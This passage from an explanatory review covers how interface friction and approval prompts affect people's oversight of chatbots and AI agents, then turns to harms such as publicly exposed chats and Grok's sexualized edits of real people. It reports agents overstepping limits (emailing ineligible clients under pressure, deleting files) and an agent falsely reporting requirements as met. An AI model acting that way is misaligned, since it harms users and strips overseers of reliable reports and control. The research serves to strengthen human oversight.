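Bo and colleagues tested three kinds of friction on advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They recruited 400 people, who each answered two hard LSAT reasoning questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. A control group saw GPT-4o's answer with a short explanation. A second group saw the same text with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw low-probability words highlighted. The fourth got an implicit answer. For the LSAT questions, this was an argument for one option that never named the option, and for the jars, it was a calculation without its last step.

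The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when their own first answer differed from GPT-4o's.

| Group | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced switching to wrong advice, and the disclaimer's effect was borderline (p = 0.05). Highlighting and implicit answers also seem to have discouraged people from taking correct advice, though those drops could be due to chance. No group's final accuracy differed significantly from the control group's. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

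Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, which the researchers measured by dividing the first column by the second (1.62, compared with 1.17 for the control group). But this was one significant result (p = 0.04) among 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests, so it could easily be a fluke.

No feature improved appropriate reliance in the jar task. With an implicit answer, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Many people apparently didn't think the last step of the calculation was worth doing. The disclaimer and highlighting had no significant effect by this measure. When the researchers counted only people who adopted the advice almost completely, the disclaimer reduced reliance on bad advice,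 while highlighting reduced reliance on good advice.

Half of the LSAT advice was wrong, which favours caution, as the error formula in the first section shows. Suppose people initially disagree with a more accurate model on 100 questions, and the model is right on 90. At the rates in the table, highlighting would prevent about 2 switches to a wrong answer and about 13 to a right one.

Bo and colleagues required everyone, including the control group, to make a first attempt, which they point out is already a form of cognitive forcing. Their results therefore show what each feature adds to a first attempt. A disclaimer might have a larger or smaller effect in an ordinary chatbot, where most people ask before they have tried.

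### Hints

Showing only part of an answer can also leave people with less to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. This fits the maze evidence in the section on explanations, where people caught errors when the whole path was easy to inspect.

Hints may be better for learning than direct answers. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments on mathematics and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. Those with AI did better at first, but their performance dropped sharply once the researchers took it away. They also gave up more often, particularly if they had used the AI to get direct answers. People who ask for direct answers may already be less motivated, so this doesn't establish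 that hints would have helped them.

### Safety cues for older users

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested a disclaimer as part of a bundle of interface features. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a service or travel decision and one about sleep and tiredness. Half also saw source labels, such as "authoritative source A", and a disclaimer panel below each answer, which said that the answer might be incomplete and recommended checking authoritative sources and consulting professionals.

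People who saw the bundle said they were more likely to verify the answers (4.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41). Their stated intention to rely on the answers hardly differed (4.97, compared with 5.03). Later, 42% of them expanded an optional box of source information, compared with 27% of people who hadn't seen the bundle, but after adjustment for differences between the groups, this gap could be due to chance.

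People read a panel with advice to check other channels and consult professionals, and the verification questions then asked whether they would. Some may have repeated the advice without meaning to follow it. The screenshots also contained no wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bundle would prevent an error. The source labels didn't refer to real sources, and in a live product such labels might make an answer look better supported than it is.

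### Waiting

A delay is the simplest friction to build, but people may not use the time to think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot running on GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a slogan or improving an email. Its answers started to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The length of the delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied and pasted.

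Longer delays made the answers seem more thoughtful. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and were asked about it, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five described using the time, for example to plan their next question. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly and the researchers didn't measure errors, but a pause that makes answers seem more thoughtful could encourage people to accept wrong ones.

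The 30-second wait in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues may have a different effect in a chatbot. Participants had a picture of the meal to look at and a choice to think about, while someone who has just typed a question into a chatbot may have nothing to do but wait.

### Unlocking the AI by making progress

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate the effect of thinking first from the effect of waiting. Their 398 participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week, most of them with a chatbot running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model newer than GPT-4o. One group could ask it to write text from the start. Another group began with a tutoring version and could use the text-writing version only after a language model detected a position and a supporting argument in the participant's essay.

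A third group also began with the tutor, but each person's unlock time matched that of someone in the progress-based group and did not depend on their own writing. A fourth group had no AI. Everyone then judged, without AI help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages contained planted errors.

| Access to the version that writes text | Share of essay copied from the AI | Minutes writing | Minutes judging passages | Errors found and correctly classified |
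|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 47% | 23.3 | 22.2 | 38% |
| After a matched delay | 25% | 27.6 | 20.3 | 45% |
| After progress | 27% | 28.0 | 17.4 | 44% |

People who unlocked the AI through progress judged the passages significantly faster than either of the other groups, but not significantly more accurately. Across all four groups, people noticed only about half of the flawed passages, even with the sources in front of them. The researchers suggest that early work on the essay gave people knowledge that made the later judgements quicker. People who had spent longer writing may instead have hurried through the second task, since everyone got the same $30.

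The group with the matched delay spent just as long writing and still took about three minutes longer to judge the passages, which is evidence against hurrying. But this comparison is weak because the researchers recruited that group separately, after the others, and only 60 of its 94 members received the unlock before they finished. Of the other 34, 14 didn't receive it in time because a timer stopped working after 20 minutes.

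The matched delay did not ensure that people wrote an argument before using the AI. When the AI unlocked for those 60 people, only 22 had written a position and a supporting argument, and 16 had written nothing.

### Questions about an AI's plan

A product can also make people think after they have seen the AI's work. In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans and carried it over into the drafts.

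Before giving a final verdict, one group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who had to identify an assumption missed the planted errors least often, and those who had to imagine a failure missed them most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore didn't clearly show that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance compared with no question, although the paper claims that it "most effectively reduced overreliance."

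A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, put the four groups in exactly the opposite order. In that analysis, people who identified an assumption were significantly less accurate than the control group. It also reversed which tasks were harder. One possible explanation is that the researchers swapped the codes for right and wrong answers by mistake in one analysis, but the paper describes the two analyses as consistent. Until someone resolves this, the experiment can't establish whether asking either question is better than asking no question.

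### Friction in every exchange

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) added friction to each exchange with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Twenty-four people wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six altered chatbots. One altered chatbot accepted only prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies about half as long as the prompt. Another required people to draft their own answer first. A third let people read replies for only 15 seconds at a time, and a fourth only while they held down four keys. The fifth replied with a single sentence, and the sixth replied only with questions.

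All six altered chatbots increased workload and writing time. People took about 3.2 minutes per paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, and requiring long prompts added another 3.4 minutes. On average, writing with any of the altered chatbots was slower than writing without AI.

People remembered more of their writing with most of the altered chatbots. On a recall scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.38 after using the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 after using the one that only asked questions and 0.88 after writing alone. Requiring a draft first produced no significant gain. The researchers suggest that people could still adopt a complete text from the model once they had contributed an idea. Making a first attempt may likewise not stop people from accepting the model's answer unchecked, but the experiment didn't measure errors.

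Some participants padded their prompts to reach the minimum length. One added strings of repeated letters, another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies, and a third wrote "things for the sake of writing things". A product team that counted only words per prompt would mistake this padding for deeper thought.

### Who benefits, and for how long

Friction seems to help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing most benefited people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy mental effort. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. If this pattern is general, the people most likely to accept an answer without thinking benefit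 least from friction.

Other differences between people may matter less. Yu and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their safety cues depended on digital skills, although family members or interviewers helped about a third of the participants complete the survey.

Friction can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors, who stop responding to warnings because they see so many. Bo and colleagues raise the same concern about their disclaimer. Their participants saw it on only four questions, in sessions that typically lasted under ten minutes. They cite earlier work in which a disclaimer reduced students' overreliance in a classroom, but a chatbot user might see the same sentence thousands of times. Permission prompts and legally required reminders could lose their effect in the same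 way.

The experiments with chatbots described above each lasted about an hour or less, so they can't show whether people get used to friction and start to overrely on the chatbot again. The closest thing to long-run evidence is *Safety Nudges* (2026), in which people used ChatGPT or Claude for at least two weeks with a browser extension that displayed warnings. The researchers caution that changes from one week to the next may reflect different tasks or people's growing awareness of being in a study about risk. They call for longer trials to find out whether people still pay attention once the warnings are no longer new.

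### The cost of caution

Warnings and delays slow users down on every answer, but users notice the benefit only if they learn that an answer was wrong. Suppose a 30-second delay before each answer cuts the share of wrong answers that people accept from 70% to 50%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people wait 500 minutes for 1,000 answers and avoid 20 errors, or 25 minutes per error avoided. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the wait rises to 250 minutes per error avoided. That may be reasonable for drug doses, but few people would accept it for recipes.

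Pausing only on doubtful answers takes less time per error prevented. In the example in the section on confidence scores, a good signal flagged 170 of 1,000 answers, including 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Pausing on those 170 would take 85 minutes and prevent 16 errors, or about 5 minutes per error. Even with the poor signal, the time per error would fall to about 8 minutes. *Safety Nudges* similarly recommends concentrating on serious concerns and not repeating warnings. However, people might assume that an answer without a pause is safe.

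A company that chooses designs by user ratings would probably reject the ones that reduced overreliance most in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Ratings can also favour a design that doesn't work. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants found imagining a failure more helpful than identifying an assumption, but those who imagined a failure missed more of the planted errors. Competition also discourages delays, because a user who dislikes waiting can switch to a chatbot that answers at once.

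Friction doesn't always annoy people, though. In Su and colleagues' experiment, writers who had to make progress to unlock the AI reported more effort than those with immediate access, but not significantly more frustration or disruption. They could get help from the tutor throughout, which may have made the restriction easier to accept.

Another option is to let users choose. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that takes people through a problem step by step instead of giving the answer. Several participants in the experiment by Chen and Gero wanted this kind of switch. One wanted the chatbot to ask questions while ideas were still forming but to give specific examples on request. But an optional mode protects only people who turn it on, and someone about to accept a wrong answer without checking it has little reason to use it.

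## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can act through software tools, for example by editing files, sending messages or buying things. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot may still notice the mistake before acting on it, but an agent takes the action itself. The user's main safeguard is therefore often a record of the agent's steps or a permission prompt, which asks them to allow or deny an action before it runs.

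Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, and it deletes a folder containing the only copy of some family photos. The interface showed a short description of the deletion, and the person clicked "Allow". This approval step may have failed because the person had already approved fifty harmless deletions and stopped reading. The description may have said "old downloads" without mentioning photos. Or the product may have asked for a review only after the deletion, when it was too late to get the photos back.

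Many products depend on people to catch such mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

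### Too many prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 198 of 200 proposed actions are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of the 200.

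Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each tester's coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But testers who clicked through quickly may have reached more prompts, which could explain part of the drop. None of the testers was working on their own code, so developers may be more careful at work.

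An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made this check, rather than approval of each action, the default for most individual and team users. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks safe ones. Anthropic also benefits commercially if its agent can work longer without stopping. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

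Many users turn the prompts off as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 report, Anthropic found that automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. The rate at which people interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%, so experienced users may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The report's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that the default setting required approval for every action, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences.

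### What the prompt leaves out

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. Approval prompts often show a command instead of its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script.

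Agents make some important choices without asking the user for approval. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents that operated web pages. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before placing an order but chose between several valid options without consulting the user. Participants also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the live page, which made them less aware of the page's manipulative features.

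An attacker could tire reviewers with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates both kinds of attack.

### Rules set in advance

Users could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks participants had given it, such as booking an airport ride. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went further than the user had asked.

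One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw prompts for only ten actions, because a model had already allowed the other eight, which were all necessary. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
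|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model first, then user | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show why they approved so many. Participants reported high control with all three designs, so their sense of control didn't reliably indicate how well they were protected.

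Some participants may have welcomed the extra actions. In the group that decided on everything, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. The blocking rates therefore don't measure how well people would stop an action that clearly harmed them.

### Every action or only the risky ones

In an invented example, an agent proposes 200 actions a day, 2 of them harmful. If the product asks the user to approve every action, the user spends 10 seconds on each prompt and stops 10% of the harmful actions. The product could instead ask only about the 10 actions it classes as high-stakes, such as payments and permanent deletions, and run the rest without asking. A careful user then spends a minute on each prompt and stops 60% of the harmful actions among those 10, while a careless user still spends 10 seconds and stops 10%.

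| Actions that need approval | Harmful actions the user sees | Harmful actions that run | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 2 | 1.8 | 33 minutes |
| 10, good selection, careful user | 1.8 | about 0.9 | 10 minutes |
| 10, poor selection, careful user | 1 | 1.4 | 10 minutes |
| 10, good selection, careless user | 1.8 | about 1.8 | under 2 minutes |

Asking about fewer actions halves the average daily harm and saves an average of 23 minutes a day if those actions are selected well and the user is careful. If they are selected poorly, an average of one harmful action a day would run without any prompt.

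The careless user saves time but is no safer, so the safety benefit depends on whether people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. The evidence for this is mixed. The 60% in the example matches the blocking rate in Yan's experiment for the group that approved every action. Prompts in that experiment described the data, recipient or amount in plain language. The group with only ten prompts didn't block more, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. At that rate, about 1.7 harmful actions would still run each day, even with good selection. Prompts probably need to be clearer as well as less frequent.

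A product can also limit the damage from a wrong approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message or moving a file to the recycle bin instead of erasing it. The person with the laptop could then recover the photos after clicking "Allow" by mistake.

### Approving a plan

An interface can also ask users to approve the whole plan before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. This suggests that users read plans more closely, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want something different.

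In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in current agents. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

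Editing did the plans more harm than good. The three correct plans scored 5 out of 5 for quality before editing and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 afterwards. In an alarm-setting task, the share of correct results fell from about 92% without editing to 78% with it. Editing did help with a currency exchange, for which the agent had put two transactions into one step and would have carried out only one. But it raised the share of correct results only from zero to about one in nine.

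Between 79% and 97% of people who couldn't edit the flawed plans said they trusted them, depending on the task and group.

A good plan can't prevent mistakes that the agent makes later. In the study by He and colleagues, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct individual actions raised the share of correct results from under 5% to over 22%, but most people still missed the problem or failed to fix it. The researchers conclude that involving people during the work helped more consistently than involving them in planning, though it made a significant difference to correct results only on this task.

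### Reviewing finished work

People who don't want to supervise an agent constantly can check its work afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reported three small studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and shows a record of its steps with screenshots. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company asked it to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of the users noticed.

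The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements, with a green tick beside each one the agent had apparently met. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the relevant step or screenshot. In the final study, 12 other employees judged answers from an agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model. Each person judged four answers with the original record and four with the new interface, and half the answers were wrong.

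| Measure | Original record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The rise in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that both were judgements of right answers, and that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. People were faster and more confident with the new design, but they caught no more errors. With so few participants, the time saving could be chance, and the evidence for higher confidence is only slightly stronger.

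The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement still got a tick when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A reviewer who trusts the ticks is therefore relying on the agent to check its own work. Participants could also do the task themselves on the web, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

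*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on finished work, in which 36 people reviewed code from an agent. Some of the code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work turned out. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

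People readily noticed defects that made the tests fail, but noticing one made them more careful only briefly, if at all. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects on the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but a run of successful work may be enough to make people stop looking for mistakes.

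### Defining the agent's task

Reviewing actions one at a time can also miss harm that is visible only when they are reviewed together. In September 2026, Voroshilov's *Intent Drift at SME Scale* simulated a Hong Kong investment firm with 38 staff. An agent had to email quarterly updates to clients, using a database of 415 contacts. Only 14 were existing clients who qualified as professional investors and had clearly agreed to receive marketing.

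One version of the system prompt listed these three conditions. The other described only the agent's role in helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then sent up to six messages pressing for more recipients, but never told the agent to ignore the conditions. The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs with the detailed prompt and 13 of 15 with the vague one. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the detailed prompt, but that figure comes from runs with only three messages.) In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people.

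The mistake was in the choice of recipients, but each email looked correct, so a compliance officer who approved them one by one would have had no reason to object. When a program checked each recipient against the conditions before sending, the agent emailed no ineligible people in 15 runs, even with the vague prompt, though it tried to email them between 2 and 12 times per run.

Voroshilov concludes that how a firm sets up its agent matters more than which model it uses. The experiment shows that setup can make a large difference with the same model, but it can't show whether changing the model would make a smaller difference. The main runs all used one DeepSeek model. Only two runs used GPT-4o, both with the vague prompt, and both stopped early at the step limit.

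The study also covers just one invented firm and one task. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, scored the results alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The rate of 13 in 15 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents break the rules in real firms.

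## Interface features and harms other than wrong answers

A chatbot can harm someone without making a mistake. Suppose a man asks one whether a rash could be a sexually transmitted infection, and it answers correctly. If the app's share button makes the conversation public, his colleagues may read it. If he hears the chatbot's warm voice every evening, he may start confiding in it instead of in his friends. An image generator can do exactly what its user asks and humiliate the person in the picture. Error rates don't capture these harms, so the evidence has to come from other measures, such as loneliness scores or counts of exposed chats.

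### Voice, text and emotional dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means needing it for comfort or company and feeling distressed without it. A voice might encourage this more than text because it sounds like a person. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this idea on 981 people in a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. The outcomes were people's own reports of loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

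According to the revised paper of October 2025, neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on these outcomes. These results supersede the stronger claims in the first version, from March, though many people may still know the trial by those claims. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a summary of the first version by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, linked brief use of voice to better wellbeing and long daily use to worse wellbeing. It also linked personal conversations to more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, to less dependence.

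With about 327 people per mode, the trial would probably have detected an average difference of a quarter of a standard deviation but could easily have missed a smaller one. An average can also hide harm to a few people. In a separate analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, OpenAI found that emotional conversations made up a large part of use for only a small group, even among heavy users of voice mode. The trial also used a version of ChatGPT from early 2025 at the latest, so newer voices may affect people differently.

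People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever mode they had. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, the direction was reversed, and people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

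Two experiments that assigned participants' AI use also had different results. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than a control group (p = 0.028) and reported more social interactions each day (p = 0.007). They knew they had given it up, which may have affected their answers. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), that trial of 183 people found no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. Neither experiment can show which chatbot features matter, because both compared a whole product with something else.

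In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used data from the MIT and OpenAI trial to study a different outcome. They counted how many participants would choose an AI, and how many would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. Participants could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
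|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for people's starting preferences, the researchers found a significantly larger shift towards AI with personal topics than with non-personal ones. However, the two groups were 11 points apart before the trial began, which is more than random assignment would usually produce, so they may have differed in other ways too. A stated preference is also not the same as loneliness or dependence. If the shift is real, it is only indirectly related to interface design, for example because suggested prompts can steer people towards personal topics.

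This was a reanalysis, not a replication, but the same paper includes two newer experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6, a much more recent model. After people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. These experiments used only text, so they can't show whether a voice makes a difference.

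The trial doesn't isolate the display layer either. All participants used ChatGPT, but text conversations contained more emotional language per message than voice conversations, so the mode changed the content of users' and the model's messages as well as their delivery. Speech can also affect accuracy. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) found that gpt-realtime, an OpenAI speech model, scored several percentage points lower on medical exam questions when they were spoken rather than written. But it agreed to act as a companion or stand-in for a person about as often in speech (58%) as in text (63%).

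Researchers can also hold the interface constant and change the model. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did this by adjusting the model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The paper reports that the relationship-seeking version made people feel slightly better in the moment (by 2.5 percentage points), but that this benefit shrank with repeated use and people's longer-term wellbeing did not improve. The evidence that the model's behaviour affects how people feel is currently stronger than the evidence that the choice between voice and text does.

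### Share buttons that published private chats

In the summer of 2025, people found intimate ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. ChatGPT let users share a conversation by creating a link to it. According to The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search*, the option to "make this chat discoverable" was a small checkbox, with fainter text below it that read "Allows it to be shown in web searches". About 4,500 chats had appeared in Google, some of them about mental health or relationships. The chats didn't include the user's name, but CPO Magazine notes that people had sometimes typed identifying details into them.

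Chats became searchable only if users chose to share them and then ticked a second box. Some users probably wanted an audience. Others may have thought "discoverable" meant that the friend they sent the link to could find the chat. An extra step protects people only if they understand what it does, and here users had to decide whether to make a chat searchable by anyone on the web while doing the much smaller task of sharing a link.

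OpenAI removed the option within a day or so of the reports. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident, as Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills "short-lived experiment" where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) reports. The company also worked with search engines to take down chats they had already indexed. Removing the checkbox prevents new exposures but doesn't delete copies that people have already made.

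Meta's AI app exposed conversations more directly, through a public "Discover" feed that users could post to with the Share button. Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) describes confessions, medical details and legal problems in the feed, and says some users seemed to think the button saved their chats privately. Meta maintained that users knew they were posting in public.

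Mozilla disagreed and started a petition, which more than 10,000 people signed. In *Meta* (2025), the Mozilla Foundation complains that the app had no clear icons and none of the sharing cues people knew from Meta's other apps. It asked Meta to use the phone's standard sharing menu and to tell people who had already posted publicly how to permanently delete their chats. The foundation calls this "educational friction", which is more specific than a general warning because it corrects one particular misunderstanding.

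The model played no part in either exposure. The harm came from who could read the chats, so a more accurate or more cautious model would not have prevented it. These are therefore the clearest examples in this section of a harm that comes from the interface. They don't show how many people misunderstood the controls, because the 4,500 chats include deliberate posts and the count leaves out people who noticed the small print and left the box empty.

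### Image editing inside a social network

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also works inside his social network X. In late December 2025, X users began editing photos of real people with a new Grok feature, using short instructions such as "remove her clothes". According to The Decoder, these images began appearing in large numbers on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

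The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok generated on X between December 29 and January 9. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualized and 101 as sexualized images that probably showed children. Scaled to all 4.6 million images, those counts give estimates of about 3 million and 23,000. Sampling error alone means the second figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and any classification mistakes would add to that uncertainty.

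Several features made abuse easy. The photos were already on X, so users didn't have to download them and find a specialist program. The tool was free at first, with daily limits (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). Grok's account also posted the results publicly, which humiliated the person in the photo and showed other users what to type. Fewer people would have seen a similar image made in a private window, and probably fewer would have thought of asking for one.

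On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok to paying users, though the standalone Grok app stayed free. The limit significantly reduced the number of images, according to a New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). About a week later, X announced that it had blocked edits of real people in revealing clothing for everyone, including subscribers. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis, but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. TechSpot cites tests by The Verge in which people in the UK could still digitally undress real women in photos.

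A paywall should mainly reduce the total number of images, while a filter should mainly reduce the share that are sexualized. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) measured the share showing people in minimal clothing, a broader category. That share fell from about half at the end of December to under 10% on January 13 and 14. X announced its block only on January 14, so it may already have been filtering requests, or paying users may have wanted different pictures. AI Forensics favours the first explanation.

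It isn't clear whether the model stayed the same. The paywall changed who could use Grok on X and didn't have to change the model, so the drop in numbers is fairly good evidence that access matters. The block changed the product layer and possibly the model too. AI Forensics also found that Grok's website and app produced far more explicit images than Grok on X did. That looks like one model with two different sets of safeguards, but a company can run different versions in different places. The model also matters, because one that reliably refused to undress people would have prevented the abuse on every interface.

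In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit images on Grok after the restrictions. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation of X in January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content and has not yet decided whether X broke the law.

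### What incidents can prove

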